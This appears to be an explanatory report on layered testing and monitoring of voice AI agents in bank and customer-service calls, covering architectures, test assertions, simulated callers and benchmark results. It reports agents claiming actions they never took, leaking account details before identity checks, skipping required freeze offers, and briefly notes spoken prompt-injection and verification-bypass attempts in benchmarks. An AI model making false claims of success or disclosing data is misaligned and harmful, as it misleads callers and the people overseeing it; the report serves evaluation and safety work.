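# Layered testing and monitoring of voice AI agents in live customer calls

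## How a voice agent works and where its behaviour can be checked

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation with a caller and can act on company systems, for example by looking up an account or ordering a bank card. Banks route card-service requests through them and clinics use them for patient intake, according to *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven voice agents on simulated bank calls. OpenAI uses one for its own English-language phone support, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents*.

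Companies can check a voice agent at four points: in simulated calls before release, in real time as it speaks, when it acts on a company system, and in a review after the call. Layered testing and monitoring means checking the same agent at all four points, in the hope that one layer catches errors another misses. How much a layer can catch depends on the data available to it, which depends on how the agent works internally.

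### The lost-card call

A caller rings a bank to report a lost card. The agent must verify the caller's identity, offer to freeze the card, order a replacement and state the delivery time.

Meyer and colleagues built their benchmark from calls of this kind. Their agent, Riley, works for a fictional bank and has five tools, which look up a customer, find a card by its last four digits, change a card's status, request a replacement and update a delivery. Each time Riley uses a tool, it sends a request to a company system, known as a tool call. The bank's policy strictly requires the caller to give the last four digits of the card first, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Riley may look up the account to compare the answers but must not read any account details back until they match. If the card is active, Riley must offer to freeze it before ordering a replacement,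 and the delivery estimate is always 14 business days.

Even so short a call can go wrong in at least four ways:

- Wrong card. The agent freezes or replaces a card that the caller did not lose, because it misheard a digit or because the customer holds several cards.
- Data disclosed before verification. The agent reads out an address or a card's status to someone who has not passed the identity check. Telling the caller which answer was wrong is also a leak, since an impostor can then try again.
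- False claim of success. The agent tells the caller that the card is frozen although it made no tool call, or the tool call failed.
- Skipped freeze offer. The agent goes straight to the replacement.

Meyer and colleagues ran every scenario 33 times, three times on each agent. Agents correctly handled 1 of 33 calls in which the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, and 13 of 33 in which an impatient caller tried to skip the offer. They were also weak on confidentiality, passing 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which answer had failed, and 11 of 33 with repeated failed verification. Clear false claims were rarer, with at least 27 among 1,290 failed test conditions, and 14 of those claims had no tool evidence behind them. A language model graded the calls, and the study had no human-graded calls for comparison, so the counts are approximate. But Ray, Dhandhania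 and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, found the same kind of false claim in a separate set of simulated customer-service calls, where one agent announced "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call.

### One turn through a cascade

A cascade is a voice agent built from three models in a row. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model produces a reply or a tool call from that text, and speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Suppose the caller opens with "I've lost my card, it ends in four four, um, one nine."

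The software first has to judge when the caller has finished speaking. The simplest detector waits for a silence of fixed length. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes the tradeoff: a short wait interrupts slow speakers, and a long one delays every reply. Meyer and colleagues aimed for about 800 milliseconds in the cascades where they could set the wait. A newer kind of detector also considers what the caller says. In an example from *Realtime*, OpenAI's reference manual for its live audio service, the system waits longer after a caller trails off with "uhhm". If the detector fires too early in the lost-card call, the agent has only two of the four digits and starts talking over the other two.

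Once the caller's turn has ended, the recogniser passes a sentence containing "4419" to the language model. The model calls the card-lookup tool with 4419 as the argument, and the bank's system returns the matching record. The model now has the customer's details in its input before the caller has verified their identity, so it can easily disclose them by mistake. If the agent works correctly, the model writes a request for the caller's name and address, and the synthesiser speaks it. Deepgram's *Architecture Overview* describes much the same sequence for a commercial service.

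The stages overlap, but their delays still add up. LiveKit, a company that makes software for building voice agents, puts the total at 300 to 600 milliseconds for a cascade. Callers in Meyer and colleagues' benchmark waited longer, with median delays of 1.19 to 5.76 seconds across the seven cascades. Such figures often measure different intervals, as Xu and colleagues warn, so the gap between them is weak evidence that either is wrong. Either way, a check inserted between two stages adds to a delay that callers can already notice.

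A cascade adds delay, but at every turn it gives the company the exact transcript that the language model read and the exact reply that it wrote. An application can run policy checks on the transcript before the model answers, and can hold back speech until the reply has passed. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends the design on these grounds for support work and for processes with many approvals.

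The text still leaves out tone of voice and overlapping speech, and checking it cannot reveal when the synthesiser misreads a correct reply. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared the audio of twelve voice agents with what each should have said. The seven cascades scored between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1 on this comparison, and across all twelve systems errors clustered in codes that mix letters and digits.

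### Speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no required text step in between where a check could run. An end-of-turn detector may still mark when the caller stopped speaking, but the model then receives the audio itself and responds with speech, a tool call or both.

Such a system usually has a transcript of the caller's words, but a different model makes it. In OpenAI's Realtime service, a separate recogniser transcribes the same audio while the speech-to-speech model prepares its answer, so the text may arrive after the reply has begun. OpenAI warns that the transcript may diverge from the model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide". In the lost-card call, the recogniser might write 4419 where the speech-to-speech model interpreted the digits as 4490. The transcript would look correct, but the agent would look up the wrong card.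 The mistake would show only in the tool call, which contains the number the model used.

Tool calls are structured text in both designs, so a rule about actions can work the same way in either, but a check on words is more reliable in a cascade. Developers can recover some control over a speech-to-speech model by switching off its automatic replies and inspecting the caller's input before it responds, as OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes. If they inspect the transcript, though, they have only a rough guide to that input.

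Many current systems fall between the two designs. Bogavelli and colleagues describe hybrids in which the language model takes in audio directly but writes its reply as text for a synthesiser, so only the output has an exact text. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, sorts openly available speech-to-speech models by how much they depend on text, and finds that the largest group takes in and produces speech but reasons in text. According to the tutorial, all production voice agents used the cascade architecture as of March 2026.

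In September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers. The model listens and speaks at the same time and can pass reasoning and tool calls to a text model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) names Yelp among the companies already answering phone calls with it. A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's report *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). When the text model handles the reasoning, the company again has text it can inspect at the point where the agent works out what to do with an account, although the voice model still speaks to the caller.

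Cascades are easier to inspect, but they don't always perform better. *From Text to Voice* (2026) gave models the same tool-calling tasks as direct audio and as transcripts, and neither method was consistently better. Bogavelli and colleagues found that a French accent reduced the share of tasks that cascades completed by 10 percentage points on average, while no speech-to-speech model had a significant drop in accuracy. However, the share of conversations with a policy violation was about 25 percentage points higher for the speech-to-speech models than for the cascades. This may be partly because the speech-to-speech models get further into each call, where there are more rules to break.

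### Why speech is harder to check than text

A caller hears a voice agent's reply as the agent produces it, so waiting for the complete reply before checking it leaves silence on the line. With a written reply, software can check the whole text before sending it, and nobody notices a one-second delay. Bogavelli and colleagues call speech "ephemeral and linear": the listener cannot skim or reread it, and the agent cannot take back an address once it has spoken it.

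Callers also interrupt. Ray and colleagues describe a simulated three-minute call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle. Eight seconds in, the agent talks over the caller. At 68 seconds the caller cuts in, and the agent stops but then says nothing for five seconds. At 82 seconds the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else in the room, and the agent answers. Later it fails to stop for a real interruption, and then correctly keeps talking through an "mm-hmm". Across their tests under realistic conditions, the agents from three providers started speaking too early in between 14% and 84% of turns. The agent that interrupted least also reacted to almost every cough and aside it should have ignored. Those models date from the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than the company's previous voice model on a test of such behaviour.

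Interruptions also leave gaps in the text record. OpenAI's models produce audio faster than the caller's phone plays it, so when the caller cuts in, part of the reply has been generated but not heard. The service can then trim the audio to the part that was played and delete its transcript of that reply, which keeps unheard words out of the model's context. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, interrupted replies keep no final transcript. If a caller cuts in halfway through the freeze offer, the text record may not show whether the agent made the offer, and a reviewer would need the recording.

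Stopping the agent's speech does not necessarily stop its actions. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which an interpretation the agent could still revise becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that a system can execute. A correction such as "no, the other card" leaves nothing to undo if it comes before that point, but after it someone has to cancel or reverse the order. LiveKit's software lets the caller's speech cancel a tool call that is still running, and the company tells developers to switch interruptions off at the start of any irreversible tool call. This protects the database from a half-finished change, but a caller who objects in time may then be unable to stop the order.

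Names and codes cause the most practical trouble, because a single wrong character can end the task. Such an error barely changes the usual measure of speech recognition, the share of words it gets wrong, so Bogavelli and colleagues scored names, dates and codes separately. Across their seven cascades, this score had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Systems that got fewer than 70% of these items right completed 37% of tasks, while the others completed 60%. These figures do not prove that mishearing causes the failures, because there were only seven systems and a vendor with a good recogniser may also have chosen a good language model. However, the failed calls that Ray and colleagues read individually suggest that it does. Agents could not get names and email addresses right even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and the rest of the call could not proceed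 without verification.

Callers have the same problem when the agent speaks. A caller who hears a wrong confirmation code cannot tell that it is wrong, because one string of characters sounds as plausible as another.

### The four layers

Before release, testers run simulated calls in which an AI system, called a simulated caller, plays a customer with a fixed goal. The testers can see the audio, the tool calls and the test database, but only for situations they thought to create.

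Real-time checks run while the agent is speaking. A separate program or model examines the agent's words and can stop them. It has only the conversation up to that point, so it cannot take into account how the call turns out.

An action gate is code that sits between the agent and a tool and blocks any tool call that breaks a rule before it runs, whatever the agent says. The gate checks the requested action, its arguments and any company records its rules use. It can't catch a false promise the agent makes aloud, because speech doesn't pass through it.

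Post-call review scores a finished call from its trace, the ordered record of what each side said and which tools the agent called, with what arguments and results. People or models assign the score, or it comes from comparing the trace with the database. Reviewers see what real customers did, but too late to change that call.

Vendors now sell these layers together. OpenAI's Presence, a product for running customer-service agents by voice and chat, combines simulations, guardrails (the vendors' word for real-time checks), approved actions and evaluation tools (Help Net Security, *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails*, July 2026). Its agents reach business systems through tools with scoped permissions, which limit what each agent may do. The bank BBVA is working with OpenAI on a version for financial customer service.

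## What makes a spoken agent's behaviour testable

An agent's behaviour is testable when the requirement is specific enough for reviewers to tell whether a recorded call meets it. "Handle lost cards properly" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about the same call if one cares most about the identity check and the other about replacing the card quickly.

Testers replace such rules with assertions, which are yes-or-no conditions on the call's trace or on the company's records when the call ends. A call passes only if it meets every assertion for its scenario.

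### Four assertions for the lost-card call

Suppose a customer has lost an active card ending in 4419, answers the identity questions correctly and asks for a replacement. The bank could test the call with four assertions:

1. When the call ends, the bank's records contain a replacement order for the card ending in 4419, and no other card has changed.
2. Until the caller's card digits, name, and address or phone number match the record, the agent reveals nothing about the account, including which answer was wrong.
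3. Whenever the agent tells the caller that a card is frozen or a replacement is on order, an earlier tool call for that action succeeded.
4. The agent offers to freeze the card before it makes the tool call that orders the replacement.

An agent that hung up immediately would pass every assertion except the one that requires a replacement order, because it would not reveal, claim or order anything. A set of only prohibitive assertions therefore favours agents that do as little as possible.

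The wording of an assertion matters, particularly for the freeze. An agent that offers a freeze, is refused, and then orders the replacement passes the assertion above. A stricter bank might require a completed freeze before any replacement, and the same call would then fail. Both versions are testable, but they are different policies, and someone at the bank has to choose between them. The bank also has to decide what counts as disclosure. An agent that repeats an address the caller has just given reveals nothing new unless it also confirms that the address is correct.

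A program can check some assertions without any judgement. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about an agent's tool calls as logical formulas that are either true or false of a given trace. The stricter freeze rule would require that, for every replacement order at position *i* in the trace, there is a successful freeze of the same card at some position *j* < *i*. The rule about offering a freeze is harder to automate because an agent can phrase an offer in many ways, and a person or a model has to decide whether a sentence counts as one.

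The benchmark *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model inside a cascade, using text in place of audio. Code checks which tools the model called, with what arguments and in what order, while a second language model judges consent, disclosure and spoken claims. Each judged criterion comes with written descriptions of what meeting, partly meeting or failing it looks like in the scenario being tested.

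They also tested the grading with pairs of calls that differed in a single planted defect, such as a claim of success after a failed tool call. In the four pairs that concerned the caller's task, all 36 verdicts were as intended. A bank could do the same by deleting the freeze offer from a passing trace and checking that the call now fails.

Precise wording also seems to help a model judge speech. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) replaced prose assertions with separate checks, each naming the value to look for and the relevant part of the call. The model's verdicts then matched a program's on 85 of 88 calls, up from 76. They also changed how the evidence was presented, so the gain may not come from wording alone.

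Even precise assertions cover only what their writers thought of. In MTVA-Bench, the judge could also report broken rules that no written criterion covered, and it reported between 162 and 1,051 of them for each model over roughly 480 calls. Mishra and colleagues read twelve of these reports and found all twelve justified, including one about a disclosure before the identity check. Twelve reports are too few to estimate how often the judge was right, but a call can clearly pass its assertions and still contain a serious error.

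### Final records, transcript and trace

Testers can apply assertions to three kinds of evidence: the state of the database when the call ends, the transcript, and the full trace.

Comparing the final database with the expected one is quick and leaves little to interpret. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test text-based customer-service agents in retail and air travel. Each task is designed to have only one correct final state. An agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly that state and its messages contain any required information, such as a refund amount.

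A leak changes no record, so this comparison cannot detect it. If the bank's agent reads a customer's address to an impostor and then refuses to order a card, the database is still as it should be. Yao and colleagues give another example, an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm, and call a passing score "necessary but not sufficient". *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, partly addresses the problem by adding a yes-or-no question about the agent's final reply in 30 of its cases.

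Under database comparison, an agent can also pass by doing nothing whenever the right outcome is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. A bank's test set has the same weakness in cases where the agent should refuse an impostor.

The timing of the comparison also matters. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grading code reset the database to work out the correct answer and never restored it. This did not affect the benchmark's own score, but anyone who read the database after grading found a different state from the one the agent had left.

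A transcript contains the leak, but "your card is frozen" looks the same in it whether or not the agent made a tool call. The transcript also doesn't show which card the agent acted on if the agent only said "your card". Callers have a similar problem because they hear the agent's words but cannot inspect its actions. Meyer and colleagues report in *VAmoS Part Deux* that 54.2% of the 2,072 calls that simulated callers considered successful had failed at least one assertion.

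The full trace records the agent's words, tool calls and tool results in order, so a reviewer can check each claim against what happened before it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used such traces to re-examine text conversations that τ-bench had scored as successes. Depending on the model and the type of task, the agent had broken a rule in 27% to 78% of them, for example by misstating a policy or inventing a price. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then did not make the tool call. A language model did the grading. The researchers also read all 131 suspect airline conversations and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent.

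Such percentages depend heavily on which rules are counted. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found a broken rule in 48 of 58 conversations in which a model had a perfect score on a successor to τ-bench. But 449 of the 723 breaches they recorded for that model consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the instructions without necessarily affecting the customer. A bank that gave this rule the same weight as the identity check would mark most of its calls as failures for a reason few customers would care about.

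A trace doesn't show when the synthesiser misreads text, an error that appears only in the recording. It can also omit tool results or list them in the wrong order, as Meyer and colleagues found when they audited verdicts for *VAmoS Part Deux*.

A reviewer with a trace still needs to know what the right outcome was. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations against rules taken from the agent's instructions, without the benchmark's answers. At the threshold they report, their main check on the agent's replies flagged only 48% of the conversations that had failed. A trace is therefore best used with the audio and a comparison of the final records.

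### VAmoS Bench

Meyer and colleagues designed VAmoS Bench to grade an agent's words and actions together. It has 100 scenarios for Riley, the bank's card agent. In 30 of them, a cooperative caller makes a simple request. Another 38 involve several dependent steps, more than one card, records that change during the call or a complicated identity check. In the remaining 32, the caller pressures the agent, for instance to skip verification. Each call runs on its own copy of the database, and a language model grades it from the conversation, the tool calls and the rows those calls returned.

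Over 3,300 calls, the agents, all available in late July 2026, had a completion rate of 63.1%. Rates ranged from 43.0% for an agent built entirely from NVIDIA models to 71.0% for one built with the open-source framework Pipecat. Only 55 calls failed to connect, so most of the failures happened during conversation. Every agent did worst on the multi-step scenarios, which had a completion rate of 52.2%, compared with 73.4% for callers who applied pressure.

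The agents were good at resisting direct attempts to get round the identity check. They passed all 33 calls in which the caller tried a bypass involving a branch manager, 32 of 33 in which the pressure came from a supposed bank employee, and 32 of 33 in which the caller spoke instructions meant to override the agent's own (prompt injection).

They were much worse at withholding information. Besides leaking details to callers who had failed verification, they passed only 11 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to extract a name or address. An agent that refuses the request but reveals which answer was wrong may only delay the fraud.

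Meyer and colleagues read the judge's explanations of failed assertions and found at least 27 false claims, made by ten of the eleven agents. Fourteen had no tool evidence behind them, four contradicted a result that a tool had returned, and nine described the account prematurely or inaccurately. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new one, but the trace contained a single replacement request and no cancellation.

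The true number is probably higher than 27. Only seven of the mismatches came from an assertion that directly required a truthful account of events, and the rest turned up in explanations of other failures. Because 81 of the 100 scenarios had just one assertion, many calls had no direct check on truthfulness, and a false claim in a call that passed would not be counted.

When callers refused the freeze, agents passed 1 of 33 calls, a result that is harder to interpret. Meyer and colleagues conclude that agents drop the required step under pressure, but they describe the policy sometimes as requiring the agent to offer a freeze and sometimes as requiring a freeze before replacement. If the judge applied the stricter reading, an agent that offered a freeze and then respected the caller's refusal would have failed just like one that never offered it. The 33 calls share the same assertion, so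 a problem with its wording could affect all of them. The contrast between resisted bypasses and leaked details is better supported because it is large and appears in several separately written scenarios.

The study relied on a single, unvalidated judge. It also didn't query the database at the end of each call, so it took a tool's report of success as evidence that the record had changed. Its authors all work for Veris AI, which developed and runs the simulation platform and benefits from showing that simulation finds problems. Small differences between agents mean little, because the NVIDIA agent's completion rate varied by 17 percentage points over its three runs, and the Pipecat agent's by 8.

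### One success and repeated success

The completion rate in VAmoS Bench is a pass@1 measure, the share of single attempts that succeed. For k attempts at the same scenario, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them succeed.

pass@k suits tasks such as writing code, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. A caller with a lost card has no such choice. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this reason, as a measure of consistency in customer service.

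If attempts are independent and an agent succeeds at scenario *i* with probability *pᵢ*, then pass@1 is the average of *pᵢ* over all scenarios, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ, and pass^k is the average of *pᵢ*ᵏ. Suppose a test has two scenarios, and agent A succeeds at each half the time, while agent B always succeeds at one and never at the other.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
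| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| pass^5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

Agent A has a 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, chance of succeeding five times in a row in each scenario. Agent B's chance is 1 in one scenario and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5.

If a thousand customers call, half with each scenario, each agent fails about 500 of them. pass^k measures how predictable those failures are, while the number of customers who have a bad call depends on pass@1 and how often each situation comes up. The bank can find Agent B's weak scenario with a few tests and send those calls to a person. Agent A may pass any given test by luck, so the bank can't safely leave any kind of call to it.

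Real agents fall between these extremes. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The model must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and been unreliable on others. Voice agents show a similar spread. Bogavelli and colleagues report a median gap of 0.44 between pass@5 and pass^5 on their combined measure of accuracy.

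Testers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With four successes in five attempts, pass^2 is 6/10, and pass^5 is 0 because one attempt failed. Bogavelli and colleagues instead raise the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, for the same five attempts. That method overestimates pass^k on average when there are few attempts, so figures from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

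Both methods also assume that one attempt does not affect the next, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states for the group-counting formula. If the agent replaces the card on its first attempt and the tester does not restore the database, the second attempt tests a different scenario.

Repeating a test does not fix a weak assertion. An agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks on every attempt, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. When Cao and colleagues required GPT-5 to follow procedure as well as reach the right final state, its pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24.

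### When reviewers disagree

Some requirements, such as tone, are hard to make testable in this way. A bank may want its agent to sound considerate to someone who has just lost a card, but people disagree about what sounds considerate and what sounds patronising.

Scoring tone as pass or fail can leave no way to distinguish between models. Cao and colleagues asked whether each agent used professional, non-dismissive language, and all three models scored a perfect 1.00. A stricter rule can flag acceptable remarks. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline agent that told a customer the updated itinerary "now makes more sense". Their system recorded a violation because the airline's policy banned subjective comments. That verdict is easy to reproduce, but many customers would have found the remark helpful.

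Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In the study by Bogavelli and colleagues, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.55 on whether an agent had kept the conversation moving towards a resolution. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.75 on the other three criteria, which were faithfulness to policy and data, brevity, and accurate speech.

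Training and a narrower question probably help annotators agree. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether specific errors that a language model had flagged in customer-service and coding tasks were real. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78. They had practised together beforehand, and checking a specific error is easier than judging a whole conversation. The figure comes from only 15 conversations and coding sessions that all three reviewed.

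Reviewers disagree for a different reason when an answer is literally true but misleading. Suppose the agent has ordered a replacement without freezing the lost card, and the caller asks, "So nobody can use the old one now?" The agent answers, "Your new card will arrive in 14 business days." This passes the assertion about false claims, but the caller may hang up believing the old card is blocked. One reviewer would fail the agent for avoiding the question, and another would pass it because it said nothing false.

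Something similar happened in three of the utility-company tasks in *VAmoS Part Deux*, where the customer's bill was up to date but an instalment on a separate payment plan was overdue. The account tool returned zero arrears, which was correct for the bill, and agents repeated the figure without checking the plan. None of the fourteen agents passed any of these tasks. The verdict was clear because Meyer and colleagues had specified the fact the agent needed to report.

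The bank can do the same for the lost card by requiring the agent to state the card's current status before the call ends if the caller asks whether anyone can still use it. Reviewers should rarely disagree about whether it did. But each time testers replace the broad rule, "do not mislead the caller", with a narrow one like this, they get more agreement between reviewers by testing only one question about one card instead of every question a caller might ask.

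*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that an item can have more than one correct rating, either because the item or criterion is ambiguous or because raters have a principled disagreement. Better wording can remove an ambiguity, but two people who understand the rule perfectly may still differ over how much sympathy a bank's agent should express. Assigning a single "correct" label hides that disagreement, and an LLM judge that matches the label may simply reflect the preferences of whoever chose it.

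A behaviour is therefore more testable the more often informed reviewers reach the same verdict from the same recording. For tone, the bank would learn more from the share of reviewers who object to a call than from a pass-or-fail result. It can track that share across versions of the agent and keep pass-or-fail assertions for requirements such as the identity check.

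## Simulated callers before deployment

Before release, there are no customer calls to check against the testers' assertions, so testers rely on simulated callers. A bank, for example, can run thousands of simulated calls without touching a real account, and can add a poor connection or background noise such as a barking dog to any of them. But the simulated caller is also an AI system, so either it or the agent can cause a call to fail.

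### How testers build a call

Testers begin by specifying what the simulated customer wants and knows. In one τ-Voice call, a caller named Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and check whether she mistyped her address. Ray and colleagues give her a name and a home address but specify that she does not remember her email address, so the agent has to identify her another way. They also instruct every caller to start vaguely, hold back details until the agent asks, and never invent facts. If the agent falls silent, the caller checks in twice and then hangs up.

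The simulated caller's goal must also determine which option the caller picks whenever the agent offers a choice. Bogavelli and colleagues attach a decision tree to each goal. For a caller rebooking a flight, the tree might set a latest departure time and a maximum fare. Without it, the caller might accept different flights on different runs, and the testers would have no single correct final state to compare with the database.

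A persona determines how the caller talks. The seven personas in τ-Voice include an impatient suburban woman who complains about being on hold and a hurried Senegalese man with a strong French accent. A language model writes each line as speech, with "um", restarts and spelled-out email addresses, and a synthesiser reads it in the persona's voice.

Software then degrades the sound. In τ-Voice's realistic setting, it mixes in street noise or other people talking, adds a car horn or a ringing phone about once a minute, and muffles a fifth of the caller's utterances, as if the caller had moved away from the microphone. It also drops about 2% of the audio in short bursts to imitate a weak connection. Even in the clean setting, it compresses every call as an ordinary phone line would.

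An interruption policy governs when the caller speaks. By default, the caller waits for one second of silence before answering. While the agent is talking, a language model checks the conversation every two seconds to determine whether the caller has heard enough to cut in. A separate prompt determines whether the caller murmurs "mm-hmm". If the agent talks over the caller, the caller stops talking after a second. The caller also occasionally coughs or says "hold on" to someone else. The clean setting turns off all these interruptions and noises.

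Each call needs its own copy of the company's records. Meyer and colleagues' *VAmoS Part Deux* introduces VAmoS Energy, a benchmark of 100 calls to a fictional electricity company. The agent works with an imitation of Stripe's billing service and a working copy of Apache Fineract, a loan management system. The researchers load both with matching accounts, take a snapshot, and start every call from a fresh clone. They also freeze the date at 10 September 2026, so a bill that is two weeks overdue in one run is still two weeks overdue in the next.

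When the call ends, testers compare the records with the expected result and check the remaining assertions. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends scoring the audio separately from the content. An agent can sound pleasant but get the order wrong, or get the order right even though the caller could barely follow the conversation.

### Separating simulated time from real time

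A capable language model may need more than a second to write the caller's next line, and synthesising the speech takes more time. On a live line, the agent would receive this delay as silence and might start talking. Ray and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the call into ticks of 200 milliseconds. In each tick, the caller and the agent exchange exactly 200 milliseconds of audio, which can be speech or silence, and both can speak at once. The call's clock advances only with the ticks, so if the caller's model takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the simulation waits and no time passes in the conversation.

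This works because the voice services that Ray and colleagues tested determine when an event happened from its position in the audio stream. They also added five-second delays on the caller's side and saw no adverse effect on the agents.

The software buffers agent speech that the caller has not yet heard. At each tick, it adds the agent's new audio to the end of the buffer, sends the first 200 milliseconds to the caller, and keeps the rest. If the caller interrupts, the software empties the buffer.

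Suppose a bank's agent produces a three-second offer to freeze a card, and the simulated caller interrupts after five ticks, or one second. The software discards the remaining two seconds. In τ-Voice, the caller's model receives a transcript of the agent's speech instead of the audio, so the software releases the text in proportion to the audio played, here the first third of the sentence. Otherwise the caller could respond to words the agent had not yet spoken.

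Testers can therefore control the timing of a call precisely and reuse the same noise in every run, although the language models still vary their replies. But the method can hide delays that real callers would notice. Company systems in τ-Voice respond instantly. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ticks in a benchmark of 3,825 calls and delivers each tool result on the next tick. A bank whose card system takes ten seconds to respond could not use either test to see how its agent handles the wait.

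*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle calls while they wait for tools to finish. The tools take 5 to 60 seconds to run, and callers add, withdraw or reprioritise requests in the meantime. When requests changed in this way, no agent obtained and reported everything it should have in more than 55% of cases. Four of the five agents tested also left out at least 23% of the required information, on average, after a caller interrupted their report.

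Some agents can't be tested in a simulation that pauses. GPT-Live-1 requires a continuous stream of audio in real time, so He and colleagues tested it without pauses. Bogavelli and colleagues use a live connection for all their calls, and in VAmoS Energy the caller is a speech-to-speech model, Gemini Live, that converses in real time. Live calls include more of the delays a customer would experience, but the caller's model has to be fast enough to keep up, and testers have less control over when it speaks.

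The three main benchmarks differ in several such respects:

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Agents | Simulated caller | Clock | Single-attempt success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice | 278 | 3 | Language model with a synthetic voice | Pausable ticks | 31–51% clean, 26–38% realistic |
| EVA-Bench | 213 | 12 | Cascade | Live | 16–50% on accuracy |
| VAmoS Energy | 100 | 14 | Speech-to-speech model | Live | 17–45% |

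The success rates are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own tasks and its own definition of success.

### How much ability agents lose in speech

τ-Voice takes its tasks from an existing text benchmark, with 114 in retail, 50 in air travel and 114 for a phone company. The tools, rules and final checks are the same, so Ray and colleagues could compare voice agents with text models on the same problems. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. In clean audio, voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51%. Under realistic conditions, they completed 26%, 35% and 38%.

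The xAI agent was 34 points behind GPT-5 in clean audio and 46 points behind in realistic audio, so most of the gap was present before anyone added noise or interruptions. Speech accounted for only part of the gap, because GPT-5 can also reason at length before it replies, which a voice agent cannot do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, a text model without this reasoning stage, completed 54% of the tasks, only slightly more than the best voice agent in clean audio.

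Voice agents have since improved quickly. In an update from Sierra, which maintains the benchmark and sells customer-service agents, Ray and colleagues report that a reasoning voice model from xAI reached 67% in April 2026, 29 points above the previous best. Its successor, Grok Voice 3.0, scored 71.6% in October, about the same as GPT-Live-1, according to 杨 (2026) in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

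He and colleagues, however, quote a Sierra figure of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on English tasks, roughly what GPT-5 achieved in text. The two results for GPT-Live-1 may come from different versions of the test, since Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a public leaderboard of speech-to-speech models, now uses τ-Voice 2.0. They may also come from different combinations of models, since OpenAI explains that developers can choose which text model GPT-Live-1 passes its reasoning to. Either way, the 26–38% in the March paper applies to agents that companies have largely had the chance to replace.

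A high score on one set of tasks may also not carry over to another. The xAI model that scored 67% on τ-Voice also came first on DuplexWorld, but with 49%. DuplexWorld includes banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, plus calls in which the agent directs a pedestrian through a city. Bhosale and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could range from 20.0% to 67.4% depending on the subject area, while the agents' ranking hardly changed. If that holds more widely, a bank can use a public benchmark to choose between agents but not to predict what share of its own calls an agent will complete.

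### Accents, noise and a television

To find out why realistic audio lowers success, Ray and colleagues added one set of difficulties at a time to the clean retail calls. Accents lowered the agents' success by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking difficulties by 7, and background noise by 4. The effects varied widely between agents. Accents lowered the xAI agent's success by 18 points and the Google agent's by 1.

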